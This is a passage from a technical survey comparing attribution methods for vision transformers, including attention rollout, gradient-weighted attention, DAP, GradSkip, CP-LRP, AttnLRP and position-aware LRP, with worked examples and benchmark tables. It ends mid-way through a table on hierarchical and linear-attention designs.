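*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) traces the practice of deleting negative values through earlier papers. The paper on the simpler method cites the paper on the original method, which offers little justification beyond saying that positive values resemble positive relevance. The 2026 paper compares deleting negative values with two alternatives, using the absolute value of the gradient or keeping its sign and drawing negative scores in blue. In the example, absolute values would give the dog 0.16 and the cat 0.13, so evidence for and against the class would look almost the same, while keeping the sign would preserve the difference.

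However, signed values can give a result with the wrong sign when a method multiplies blocks together. If a cat patch passes its content to a neighbouring patch, which passes it to the class token and lowers the "dog" score, the entries for both steps are negative. Their product is positive, so the cat patch would appear as evidence for "dog". Removing negative values avoids this error but also removes all opposing evidence.

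The dividing line at zero is also partly arbitrary. The attention weights in each row sum to 1, so adding the same vector to every patch's value changes the head's output by the same amount wherever the head attends, but it also shifts every gradient in the row. If it raises all four gradients in the example by 0.5, the mean products become 0.36 for the dog and 0.07 for the cat. The cat patch now counts as evidence for "dog", even though moving attention from the cat to the dog would raise the score as much as before.

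Implementations also differ in the order of the steps. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, uses the simpler method as a baseline but adds up the heads before it removes negative values. For a patch with products of 0.3 and −0.2 in two heads, the published order gives a mean of 0.15, while *DEX-AR*'s order gives a sum of 0.1. With 12 heads, using a sum instead of a mean also makes each block's matrix up to 12 times larger relative to the identity, so chains through several patches have more influence on the map.

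Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examined how well such scores match the direction of a feature's effect. A method commits a violation when, for example, it gives a high positive weight to a feature that suppresses the prediction. Most of the methods they tested had this problem, and raw attention had it worst. Deleting negative products should prevent some violations, but it can't prevent those where the gradient has the wrong sign for the effect of removing the whole patch.

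### The ImageNet results from 2021

Chefer and colleagues compared their original method with five others on ViT-Base. "LRP" here applies the older rules all the way back to the image, without Chefer and colleagues' corrections for products and skip connections. "Partial LRP" stops at the last block's attention weights and displays their relevance. The masking columns give the area under the accuracy curve, in percent.

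| Method | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | mAP | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 55.42 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.82 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP | 32.89 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Partial LRP | 57.94 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
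| Original method | 61.95 | 79.70 | 86.03 | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The original method scored best on every measure, but some of its leads were small. It beat rollout by 6.5 points of mIoU, but by only about 1 point in the test that removed the least relevant pixels first. The very poor LRP result shows that the older rules fail on a ViT, but not that all relevance propagation must.

These figures come from maps of the class the model predicted. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct class instead, their method's masking scores improved to 16.04 and 55.04. The LRP scores barely changed, which suggests that its maps hardly depended on the class.

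They also removed parts of the method:

| Version | mIoU | Most relevant masked first | Least relevant masked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention in place of its gradient | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Last block only | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Second block from the input only | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

The last block alone already beat rollout on two of these three measures, so multiplying across blocks contributed only a modest part of the gain. This is expected if the map is close to a sum over blocks. Chefer and colleagues attribute the advantage mostly to combining relevance with attention gradients.

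LRP mattered even less. The simpler method scored 17.32 on the test that masks the most relevant pixels first, slightly worse than the original's 17.03, and 54.61 on the reverse test, slightly better than 54.16. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP can be removed. The evidence supports this for ranking the patches of ViT-Base, because masking tests depend only on the order in which pixels are masked. The tests don't measure whether the scores sum to a meaningful total, and that property was the main reason for using LRP.

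### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

In both methods, gradients weight individual attention entries. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, instead use a finished Grad-CAM map to steer rollout. Their method, DAP, computes Grad-CAM once for the predicted class and rescales the patch scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. These numbers, together with a fixed 1 for the class token, form a list of priors $d_j$. In every block, DAP multiplies the averaged attention by the priors of both tokens and rescales each row to sum to 1:

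$$T_{ij}=\frac{(A+I)_{ij}\,d_i\,d_j}{\sum_k (A+I)_{ik}\,d_i\,d_k}$$

It then multiplies the matrices $T$ across blocks, as rollout does.

The factor $d_i$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. DAP was meant to favour connections between two relevant tokens, but it only favours relevant sources, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-layer example from the rollout section, the class token's upper row is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) after averaging with the identity. With priors of 1 for the dog and 0.25 for the cat, the row becomes about (0.77, 0.13, 0.10), so the dog now has more weight than the cat.

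The rescaling gives at least one patch in every image a prior of exactly 0, so that patch scores 0 in the final map however much attention it gets. If the Grad-CAM version sets negative values to zero first, this can happen to a large part of the image. DAP therefore can't recover evidence that Grad-CAM misses, and its maps depend on which version of Grad-CAM supplies the priors.

Jo and colleagues tested the method on 800 ImageNet training images from 200 classes. The table includes LeGrad, which takes gradients with respect to the attention maps and combines them across layers. Class sensitivity measures how much the ranking of patches changes between the predicted class and the runner-up. The published formula is $1-\rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two maps. This formula would give 0.5 for identical maps, but the paper reports 0 for rollout, which produces the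 same map for every class, so the values were probably computed with $(1-\rho)/2$.

| Method | ViT-B deletion | ViT-B insertion | ViT-B class sensitivity | ViT-L deletion | ViT-L insertion | ViT-L class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 | 0.564 | 0.694 | 0.000 |
| Chefer and colleagues' original method | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.027 | 0.609 | 0.632 | 0.092 |
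| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 | 0.383 | 0.795 | 0.355 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.110 | 0.379 | 0.794 | 0.126 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.146 | 0.343 | 0.805 | 0.132 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 | 0.398 | 0.798 | 0.355 |

DAP clearly improves on rollout in these larger models, but on ViT-T, the smallest, it does worse on both deletion (0.200 against 0.187) and insertion (0.510 against 0.533). Its scores are very close to Grad-CAM's in all four models, so most of the improvement probably comes from the Grad-CAM map rather than from combining it with attention.

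The ablation supports the same conclusion. Ordinary rollout, multiplied by the priors only once at the end, had a class sensitivity of 0.252 on ViT-B, compared with 0.259 for DAP. With only the top 10% of patches visible, the model kept 62.9% and 63.3% of its confidence, respectively. DAP's maps were more concentrated, but that doesn't make them more accurate. Jo and colleagues also emphasize that DAP's intermediate maps agree much better with its final map. This agreement measures the method's consistency with itself, and the paper reports it as both 0.103 and 0.865 on the same model, so it is hard to interpret.

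The comparison also weakens the 2021 results. The original method of Chefer and colleagues did worse than rollout on ViT-L, the larger model. On ViT-B, its class sensitivity of 0.027 implies a rank correlation of about 0.95 between the maps for the two classes, so its maps barely differed here, although they can differ between classes. Some similarity is reasonable because the runner-up is often a closely related class, such as another breed of dog, but Grad-CAM's maps for the same pairs of classes were much more distinct.

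### Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation

GradSkip, the method of Buratti and colleagues, changes both how heads are combined and how relevance passes through skip connections. It weights each head by a gradient score and a concentration score, which count equally. The gradient score is the sum of the head's attention weights, each multiplied by the length of the gradient at the token it points to. If this score is below a quarter of the highest in the block, it is set to zero. The concentration score is the Gini coefficient of the head's attention weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest.

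An experiment by Buratti and colleagues supports the use of concentration. When they built maps from only the most concentrated quarter of heads, the difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.264 higher on average than with all heads. When they used only the least concentrated quarter, it was 0.091 lower.

GradSkip then combines the heads with weights $\omega_h$ and passes relevance from token $i$ to token $j$ in proportion to

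$$W_{ij}=\Big(\sum_h\omega_hA_{h,ij}\Big)\,\lVert\nabla O_i\rVert\,\lVert O_j\rVert$$

where $O_j$ is the block's output for token $j$. Like DAP, it rescales each row to sum to 1, so the gradient factor $\lVert\nabla O_i\rVert$ cancels and doesn't affect the division among sources. The factor $\lVert O_j\rVert$ remains and favours tokens with a large norm. In ViTs with the outlier tokens described earlier, this could send relevance to patches of plain background.

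GradSkip discards the class token and traces relevance only among the patches. Buratti and colleagues acknowledge that this may lose useful information in standard ViTs, where the class token collects information in every block. GradSkip starts by dividing the relevance among the patches according to their absolute gradients and activations in the last layer. But if the classifier reads only the class token, the patches' gradients are zero at the last block's output. This leaves Grad-CAM blank there and makes GradSkip's formula divide zero by zero. A working version must take the features from an earlier point, which the formula doesn't identify.

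The empirical results are nevertheless strong. GradSkip's insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.45 for ViT-Base was also slightly higher than the 0.43 for MUTEX, a perturbation method that builds its masks from the attention matrices. GradSkip needed 69 billion floating-point operations per map, compared with about 1,003 billion for MUTEX and 378 billion for Chefer and colleagues' original method. In the test for faithfulness violations, where lower is better, GradSkip scored 0.11, MUTEX 0.14 and the original method 0.21. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images, the insertion-minus-deletion scores were 0.49 for GradSkip, 0.46 for MUTEX and 0.21 for the original method.

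GradSkip's advantage on ImageNet depends heavily on two settings. Without the threshold that removes heads with weak gradients, its score falls from 0.45 to 0.37, below MUTEX. Weighting the heads by concentration alone gives 0.33, and weighting them by gradients alone gives 0.35. Buratti and colleagues chose the settings on ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images, so the ImageNet score may be somewhat inflated. They tuned the competing methods too, and the good results on blood cells suggest that the settings are useful beyond ImageNet.

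### Whether the scores have a unit

Nishankar and colleagues distinguish methods that divide the prediction among the pixels from methods that only rank pixels by an unconstrained score. The original method of Chefer and colleagues has elements of both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as conserving relevance at each layer, which is true of its LRP pass. But the method then produces the heatmap by multiplying by gradients, deleting negative values, averaging over heads and multiplying across blocks, and none of these steps preserves the total relevance.

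The simpler method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to estimate an amount of the logit, but these amounts don't add up to the logit. Ali and colleagues show that gradient times input isn't conserved through attention heads, so some heads can have too much or too little influence. After the method multiplies across blocks, the resulting values are no longer amounts of the logit.

An example model has two blocks with one head each. In the lower block, patch B starts empty and receives 0.5 of patch C's value of 2, so it then holds 1. In the upper block, the class token receives 0.5 of patch B's value and 0.3 of patch A's value, which is 1. Nothing else contributes, so the logit is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the 0.5 comes entirely from patch C.

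In the upper block, gradient times attention is 0.5 for patch B and 0.3 for patch A. In the lower block, it is 0.5 for the step from C to B, because this gradient already includes the later step to the class token. The method multiplies the values for the two steps, which gives patch C a score of 0.5·0.5 = 0.25.

| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the logit | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
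| Heatmap | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Heatmap if all logits double | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores for patches A and B are contributions to the logit, while the score for patch C is the square of such a contribution. Doubling all the logits doesn't change the predicted class or any patch's share of the logit, but it moves patch C from below patch A to above it. So even the ranking of the patches depends on the scale of the logits. The ranking can also depend on whether one explains the logit or the probability. If the opposing logits don't depend on the patches, switching between the two changes only the overall scale.

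DAP and GradSkip don't have this problem with scale because they normalize their gradient scores and the rows of their matrices, so doubling the logits leaves their maps unchanged. Each row of DAP's final matrix sums to 1, and so do GradSkip's patch scores, but neither total represents the logit. DAP's scores are probabilities in a random walk guided by Grad-CAM. GradSkip's scores are shares of a total built from absolute values, so a patch with 30% of the relevance may have lowered the class score.

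## Relevance propagation through the attention operation

To score patches by their shares of the logit, an LRP method has to propagate relevance backward through attention. The rule for linear layers doesn't specify how to divide relevance between the attention weights and the values, because both depend on the image. CP-LRP assigns all of it to the values. AttnLRP assigns half to the values and propagates the other half through the softmax to the queries and keys.

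### Why gradient times input fails in attention

Suppose the class token attends to two patches with raw scores of 1.386 and 0, which the softmax converts to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Let each value vector be a single number, 1 for patch 1 and 2 for patch 2. The head's output is then 0.8·1 + 0.2·2 = 1.2. For simplicity, let this output be the logit, so the total relevance to divide is 1.2.

Gradient times input gives the two values 0.8 and 0.4, which already add up to 1.2. But the output $o=\sum_jA_jv_j$ also depends on the raw scores $s_i$:

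$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i}=A_i\,(v_i-o)$$

For patch 1 this is 0.8·(1 − 1.2) = −0.16. It is negative because more attention to patch 1 means less attention to patch 2, which has the larger value. Multiplying by the score of 1.386 gives −0.22. The score is the product of a query and a key, so each receives −0.22, and the total falls to 1.2 − 0.44 = 0.76.

Ali and colleagues trace this error to the attention-weighted covariance between the raw scores and the values. In the example, the covariance is −0.22 and the error is twice that. The error disappears only if scores and values are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the network computes both from the same tokens.

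### CP-LRP: fixed attention weights

Ali and colleagues' solution, now usually called CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and the proportional rule applies:

$$R(v_j)=\frac{A_jv_j}{\sum_m A_mv_m}\,R(o)$$

The values receive 0.8 and 0.4, which together make up all the relevance. Using this rule and treating the LayerNorm denominator as a constant takes no longer than ordinary gradient times input, and usually less time, because the backward pass has fewer paths to follow. Ali and colleagues note that researchers had already used and justified the same approach for LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network that multiplies signals by learned gates.

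The drawback of CP-LRP is that it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Suppose a dog's leash changes the class token in an early block, and this makes the class token attend to the dog's face in the next block. CP-LRP assigns relevance to the leash for any content it passed on, but not for redirecting attention to the face.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews, tweets, molecules and handwritten digits, and report that it beat existing methods in most tests. For the digits, they cut each image into superpixels and used a graph transformer. They did not test a ViT on photographs, so the evidence for ViTs comes from later papers.

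### AttnLRP: an equal split and a rule for the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP leaves out part of the computation. Their method first divides each product $A_jv_j$ equally between its factors:

$$R(A_j)=R(v_j)=\frac12\,\frac{A_jv_j}{o}\,R(o)$$

In the example, the values receive 0.4 and 0.2, and so do the attention weights. This equal split follows from Shapley values if both factors have a baseline of zero, because setting either factor to zero makes the product zero.

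However, zero is a questionable baseline for attention weights, because each row must sum to 1 and so can never be all zeros. If we start from uniform attention, with both weights at 0.5, Shapley values assign 0.65 and 0.70 to the two values, and 0.15 and −0.30 to the two weights. The total is still 1.2, but the weights' combined share falls from 0.6 to −0.15. The equal split therefore depends on using the zero baseline.

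The relevance of the weights must then pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by a linear function around the actual scores, which leads to the rule

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Big(R(A_i)-A_i\sum_jR(A_j)\Big)$$

For patch 1 this gives 1.386·(0.4 − 0.8·0.6) ≈ −0.11. For patch 2 it gives 0 because its score is 0. A further equal split assigns about −0.055 each to the class token's query and patch 1's key.

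The negative sign is informative because the attention that patch 1 attracts lowers the output. We can check this by masking one patch at a time, so that the softmax gives all the attention to the other. The output rises from 1.2 to 2 without patch 1 and falls to 1 without patch 2.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value | 1 | 2 |
| CP-LRP | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| AttnLRP, through the value | 0.4 | 0.2 |
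| AttnLRP, through the raw score | −0.11 | 0 |
| Fall in the output if the patch is masked | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Both methods rank patch 1 first, although removing it raises the output. For a single head, masking patch $i$ lowers the output by $A_i(v_i-o)/(1-A_i)$, so the output falls only if the patch's value is above $o$, the average that the head computes. CP-LRP uses $A_iv_i$, which leaves out that comparison. AttnLRP's softmax rule includes it but multiplies it by the raw score, giving $R(s_i)=\frac12 s_iA_i(v_i-o)$ here. A patch with a raw score of zero therefore gets no relevance through this path, even though it still receives attention. With only two patches, masking one has an unusually large effect on the other, but the masking formula holds for any number of patches.

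### Where the missing relevance goes

In the example, 0.6 of relevance enters the softmax and −0.11 comes out. Achtibat and colleagues explain the difference with a hidden bias. A linear approximation has a part proportional to the scores and a constant, and the constant receives the relevance that the rule can't assign to the scores. Here it receives 0.71, more than entered the softmax, and the total is 0.6 − 0.11 + 0.71 = 1.2. They acknowledge that this technically violates conservation, but because the original LRP paper treats a bias as an additional neuron, they regard the relevance as "preserved, rather than lost". They argue that the softmax needs such a term because its outputs are $1/N$ for $N$ tokens even when every score is zero.

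They also explain why they don't force the scores to receive the full amount:

- One could pass relevance through the softmax unchanged, as the original method of Chefer and colleagues does. Patch 2's score of 0 would then receive 0.2, and the next step would divide by that zero. Sharing the bias equally among the scores causes the same problem. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on LLaMA 2, a language model, relevance values reached about $10^{15}$, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.
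- One could leave out the bias and rescale the rest. This can reverse signs. In the example, patch 1's score would receive 0.6 instead of −0.11.

Later papers disagree about whether AttnLRP conserves relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states that AttnLRP's rules conserve it locally. Nishankar and colleagues say in HiLRP's literature review that the rules conserve relevance through a transformer block, but say in its method section that the softmax rule doesn't. Both descriptions can be defended, depending on whether the relevance assigned to the hidden bias counts toward the total. A heatmap leaves out the bias's share, so AttnLRP's patch scores generally don't add up to the logit.

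Propagation can lose much of the relevance. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, 0.29 of the relevance remained with the softmax rule and 0.82 with CP-LRP. They call the AttnLRP result a "contrast-enhanced heuristic" rather than a decomposition of the logit, and use CP-LRP by default.

Such a loss could also distort the map. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, so the hidden bias absorbs almost all of the half of the relevance that AttnLRP sends to the softmax. Relevance still reaches the image through the values, as Achtibat and colleagues point out, but the head passes on only about half of what it receives, while a skip connection passes on everything it receives. AttnLRP therefore probably understates the information that arrives through sharply focused heads.

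CP-LRP loses less relevance because it doesn't explain the attention weights, so its better total isn't evidence that it divides the relevance correctly. Nishankar and colleagues found that the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B, even though it more than doubled the conservation error. They attribute the better localization to double-counting a shortcut through the class token's attention. In their Pointing Game tests on ViT-B, AttnLRP scored 0.78 and HiLRP, which uses CP-LRP for attention, scored 0.70. On DeiT-B, which has almost the same architecture but different training, AttnLRP scored 0.84 and HiLRP 0.90. Each score comes from only 100 images, so these results don't establish a general advantage for either rule.

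### Results on ViTs and language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. Each score is the area between the LeRF and MoRF masking curves, measured on the logit, and a higher score is better. The table includes two versions of CP-LRP, one with the epsilon rule in the linear layers and one with the gamma rule.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
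| Random map | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Chefer and colleagues' simpler method | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

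AttnLRP scored best on all three models, but its advantage over CP-LRP with the gamma rule was only 1% to 3%. On ViT-B/16, using the gamma rule for CP-LRP's linear layers raised its score by 3.53, and switching from that version to AttnLRP added 0.13. So almost all of AttnLRP's lead over the original CP-LRP comes from its rule for linear layers rather than from how it handles attention. Achtibat and colleagues therefore advise users of ordinary ViTs to bypass the softmax if efficiency matters, and to use their other rules elsewhere.

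The gamma rule helps by reducing noise, which Achtibat and colleagues saw clearly in ViTs but not in language models. Their version of the rule strengthens contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output, which avoids the standard rule's problem with negative activations. They use $\gamma=0.25$ for the convolution that embeds the patches, $\gamma=0.05$ for the linear layers outside attention, and the epsilon rule for the linear projections inside attention. They chose these settings using the same kind of masking experiment. This may favour the two gamma versions somewhat, although they also tuned the rollout methods. They warn that other models may need different values.

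Achtibat and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with KernelSHAP, but they ran KernelSHAP with only 2,000 samples on about 100 superpixels per image. In Covert and colleagues' tests, KernelSHAP needed far more samples to converge on ViT patches. The result shows that AttnLRP gives a better ranking than a low-sample approximation of Shapley values, but not how it compares with exact values.

The attention rule made a larger difference in language models. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and switched to AttnLRP's rules one layer type at a time. For LLaMA 2 predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the new attention rule raised the masking score from 7.85 to 9.49, and new rules for the gated MLPs then raised it to 10.93.

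Another test measured how often the most relevant word was part of the correct answer to a question. For Mixtral, a language model that routes each token to a few of several MLPs, the attention rule raised this accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, and adding rules for the gated MLPs and routing layers raised it to 0.96. For Flan-T5-XL, which has ordinary MLPs like a ViT, the total gain was much smaller, from about 0.90 to 0.94. A plain ViT has neither gated MLPs nor routing, so most of the reasons for preferring AttnLRP in the largest language models don't apply to it.

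Unlike CP-LRP, AttnLRP assigns relevance to queries and keys, so researchers can use it to study which features made a head attend to a patch. The scores don't measure this advantage. Both methods need explicit attention weights, so neither works with fast implementations such as FlashAttention, which don't store them.

### Scores that depend on the order of multiplication

You et al. criticize the equal split because it can give different explanations of the same function. Their example is the product of three inputs, 2·3·4 = 24, which a network can compute by multiplying either the first two inputs first or the last two first.

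| Order of multiplication | $x_1=2$ | $x_2=3$ | $x_3=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

With $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, then splits the product's 12 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_3$ are swapped. The function doesn't justify this difference, since the output and all the gradients are the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. Achtibat and colleagues' rule also covers products of more than two factors, and would give each input 8 if it treated the whole product as one operation. The inconsistency therefore comes from applying an equal split repeatedly.

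Attention without a softmax has the same structure, because $(QK^\top)V=Q(K^\top V)$. If a network computes $QK^\top$ first, the values receive half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. If it computes $K^\top V$ first, the queries receive half. You et al. tested this on a small network without a softmax that recognized handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. When they ran the same trained weights in both orders, the two sets of AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79.

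They also compared the maps with leave-one-out scores, calculated by setting one pixel at a time to zero. AttnLRP's correlation with these scores was 0.07 for one order and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both orders, but its correlation was −0.37. A method that gives consistent maps for the same function therefore does not necessarily predict the effect of removing a pixel.

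The experiment shows that the sizes of the shares depend on how the computation is arranged. It doesn't show that AttnLRP gives two different maps for one plain ViT, because a plain ViT has a softmax between the two products, so one can't change their order. In ViTs with linear attention, which omits the softmax to save computation, two implementations of the same layer could produce different maps. CP-LRP avoids the problem if it holds both queries and keys fixed, because the gradient of the output with respect to the values is the same in either order.

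You et al. suggest treating a larger part of the attention block as one operation, but leave developing such a rule to future work. The idea resembles a common step in LRP for CNNs, merging a normalization layer into the convolution before it.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues then tested which method better predicts the effect of removing a token in a real transformer. They used BERT, a 12-layer text model, on sentences from movie reviews (SST) and complete reviews (IMDB), so the results may not transfer to images. They masked one token at a time in the attention layers, recorded the change in the logit, and calculated its correlation with each method's scores. They also measured the area between the two masking curves; a larger area is better.

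| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Masking score, SST | Masking score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than the other LRP method did, but the two were practically equal on complete reviews. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts carry more overlapping information. The masking scores on IMDB support this explanation, since both LRP methods did about twice as well as leave-one-out, which underrates repeated evidence. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a weak test of an explanation when the input is redundant, as photographs often are.

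You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule and suggest two reasons. If all scores are equal, attention is uniform by default, so spreading relevance evenly reflects this default rather than evidence in the input. If scores are large but similar, a linear approximation can miss the effect of completely removing a token.

They also applied CP-LRP in some layers and AttnLRP in the rest. CP-LRP improved the correlation most in the middle and late layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in early layers. Several of the middle and late layers also had flatter attention, which fits the proposed explanation. However, CP-LRP not only bypasses the softmax but also gives the values all of the relevance, whereas AttnLRP gives them half. This second change alone increases the influence of attention relative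 to the skip connections, so the comparison can't show how much of the error comes from the softmax rule. Giving the values half the relevance and discarding the rest could separate the two effects, but You and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Relevance for position embeddings

Relevance can also end up outside the patches at the very start of the network. A ViT adds a learned position vector $P_i$ to each embedded patch $E_i$, so part of the relevance that reaches their sum $z_i$ belongs to the position vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers discard this part. Their method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), keeps it. For each entry of the vectors, it applies the epsilon rule for addition:

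$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

If one entry of the patch embedding is 3, the same entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has relevance 2, the patch content gets 1.5 and the position gets 0.5. A heatmap that includes only the pixels would omit the position's 0.5. PA-LRP adds the position vector's relevance to the patch's and uses AttnLRP for the rest of the network.

Some newer transformers instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on each token's position. PA-LRP then takes half the relevance of each token's rotated query and half that of its rotated key, and sums these over the layers. This requires a method that sends relevance to queries and keys, so it works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP.

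Bakish and colleagues tested the rule for added position vectors on three sizes of DeiT. The masking columns give the area under the accuracy curve for the predicted class, in percent.

| Model and method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, AttnLRP | 10.78 | 52.19 | 50.10 |
| DeiT-Base, PA-LRP | 9.92 | 54.97 | 51.40 |
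| DeiT-Small, AttnLRP | 10.51 | 50.66 | 50.00 |
| DeiT-Small, PA-LRP | 9.14 | 53.48 | 51.70 |
| DeiT-Tiny, AttnLRP | 2.80 | 43.83 | 52.85 |
| DeiT-Tiny, PA-LRP | 3.58 | 50.13 | 55.92 |

PA-LRP did better on segmentation and in every test that masked the least relevant pixels first. In tests that masked the most relevant pixels first, it did worse in three of six cases, counting maps for both the predicted and the correct class, by at most 1.2 points. This suggests that PA-LRP covers more of the object but isn't consistently better at finding the most important pixels.

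Bakish and colleagues also drew maps from position relevance alone. In their examples, these maps covered whole animals, while AttnLRP highlighted scattered patches. They suggest that position relevance captures structure and the usual context of objects, such as boats on water. But the position vectors are the same for every image, so the shape of the animal can enter these maps only through the relevance that flows back from later layers. A clear outline therefore doesn't show that the model used the animal's location to classify it.

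The case that PA-LRP divides the logit more completely is weaker than the case for its rule. The rule conserves relevance when it splits $z_i$, but the final map adds up only positive contributions, so its total no longer equals the logit. The masking tests also don't examine position relevance directly, because masking a patch changes its pixels but not its position vector, to which PA-LRP assigns the additional relevance.

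## Windowed, pooled and linear-attention designs

Attention rollout, AttnLRP and most of the other methods described so far assume a plain ViT, whose token grid stays the same size in every block. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021) call this structure "columnar" in *Pyramid Vision Transformer*. Many CNNs instead build a pyramid of feature maps, starting with a fine grid and shrinking it in stages. Systems that locate or outline objects often rely on such a pyramid, so many later ViTs use one too.

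Grad-CAM uses a CNN's final feature map, which has an exact counterpart in a hierarchical ViT but not in a plain one. However, hierarchical ViTs build their pyramid with new operations, such as windowed attention and patch merging, and neither rollout nor AttnLRP has rules for them.

### How the designs shrink the grid

Swin, the best-known hierarchical ViT, starts with patches of 4×4 pixels, so a 224×224 photograph gives a 56×56 grid of 3,136 tokens. Between its four stages, patch merging combines each 2×2 group of tokens into one, so the last grid is 7×7. *Relaxed Attention for Transformer Models* (2022) describes how this merging reduces the resolution and doubles the number of channels.

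Attention between all 3,136 tokens would need 9.8 million weights per head. Swin reduces this to about 154,000 by letting tokens attend only within windows of 7×7 tokens. In every other block, it shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders. On the first grid, shifting would turn 64 windows into 81, some of them smaller. *Swin Transformer* (2021) avoids this by moving tokens that leave the grid on one side to the opposite side (a cyclic shift) and masking attention between tokens that aren't neighbours in the image. According to *What Makes for Hierarchical Vision Transformer?* (2021), most of Swin's successors keep this design and change only how the windows exchange information, for example by shuffling tokens.

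PVT, the pyramid model of Wang and colleagues, lets every token attend to the whole image but shrinks the grid of keys and values. If that grid is an eighth as wide and an eighth as high, each of 3,136 tokens attends to only 49 positions. MaxViT alternates between attention within small blocks and attention among tokens spaced evenly across the image. MobileViT combines convolutions with transformer blocks, and its second version computes one attention weight per token instead of one per pair of tokens.

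EfficientViT replaces the softmax. Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, use linear attention, which measures the similarity of a query and a key by setting their negative entries to zero (ReLU) and multiplying:

$$O_i=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(q_i)\,\big(\sum_j\mathrm{ReLU}(k_j)^\top v_j\big)}{\mathrm{ReLU}(q_i)\,\big(\sum_j\mathrm{ReLU}(k_j)^\top\big)}$$

The two sums in brackets are the same for every token $i$, so the network computes them only once. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the number of tokens rather than quadratically, and the network never computes an attention matrix.

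Linear attention also can't focus sharply. Suppose a query's similarities to three keys are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax attention gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while linear attention gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Doubling the query vector sharpens the softmax weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 but leaves the linear weights unchanged, because the factor of 2 cancels. Cai and colleagues compensate with convolutions that capture local detail.

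### What each change breaks

| Design | Main change | Why attention-based methods fail |
|---|---|---|
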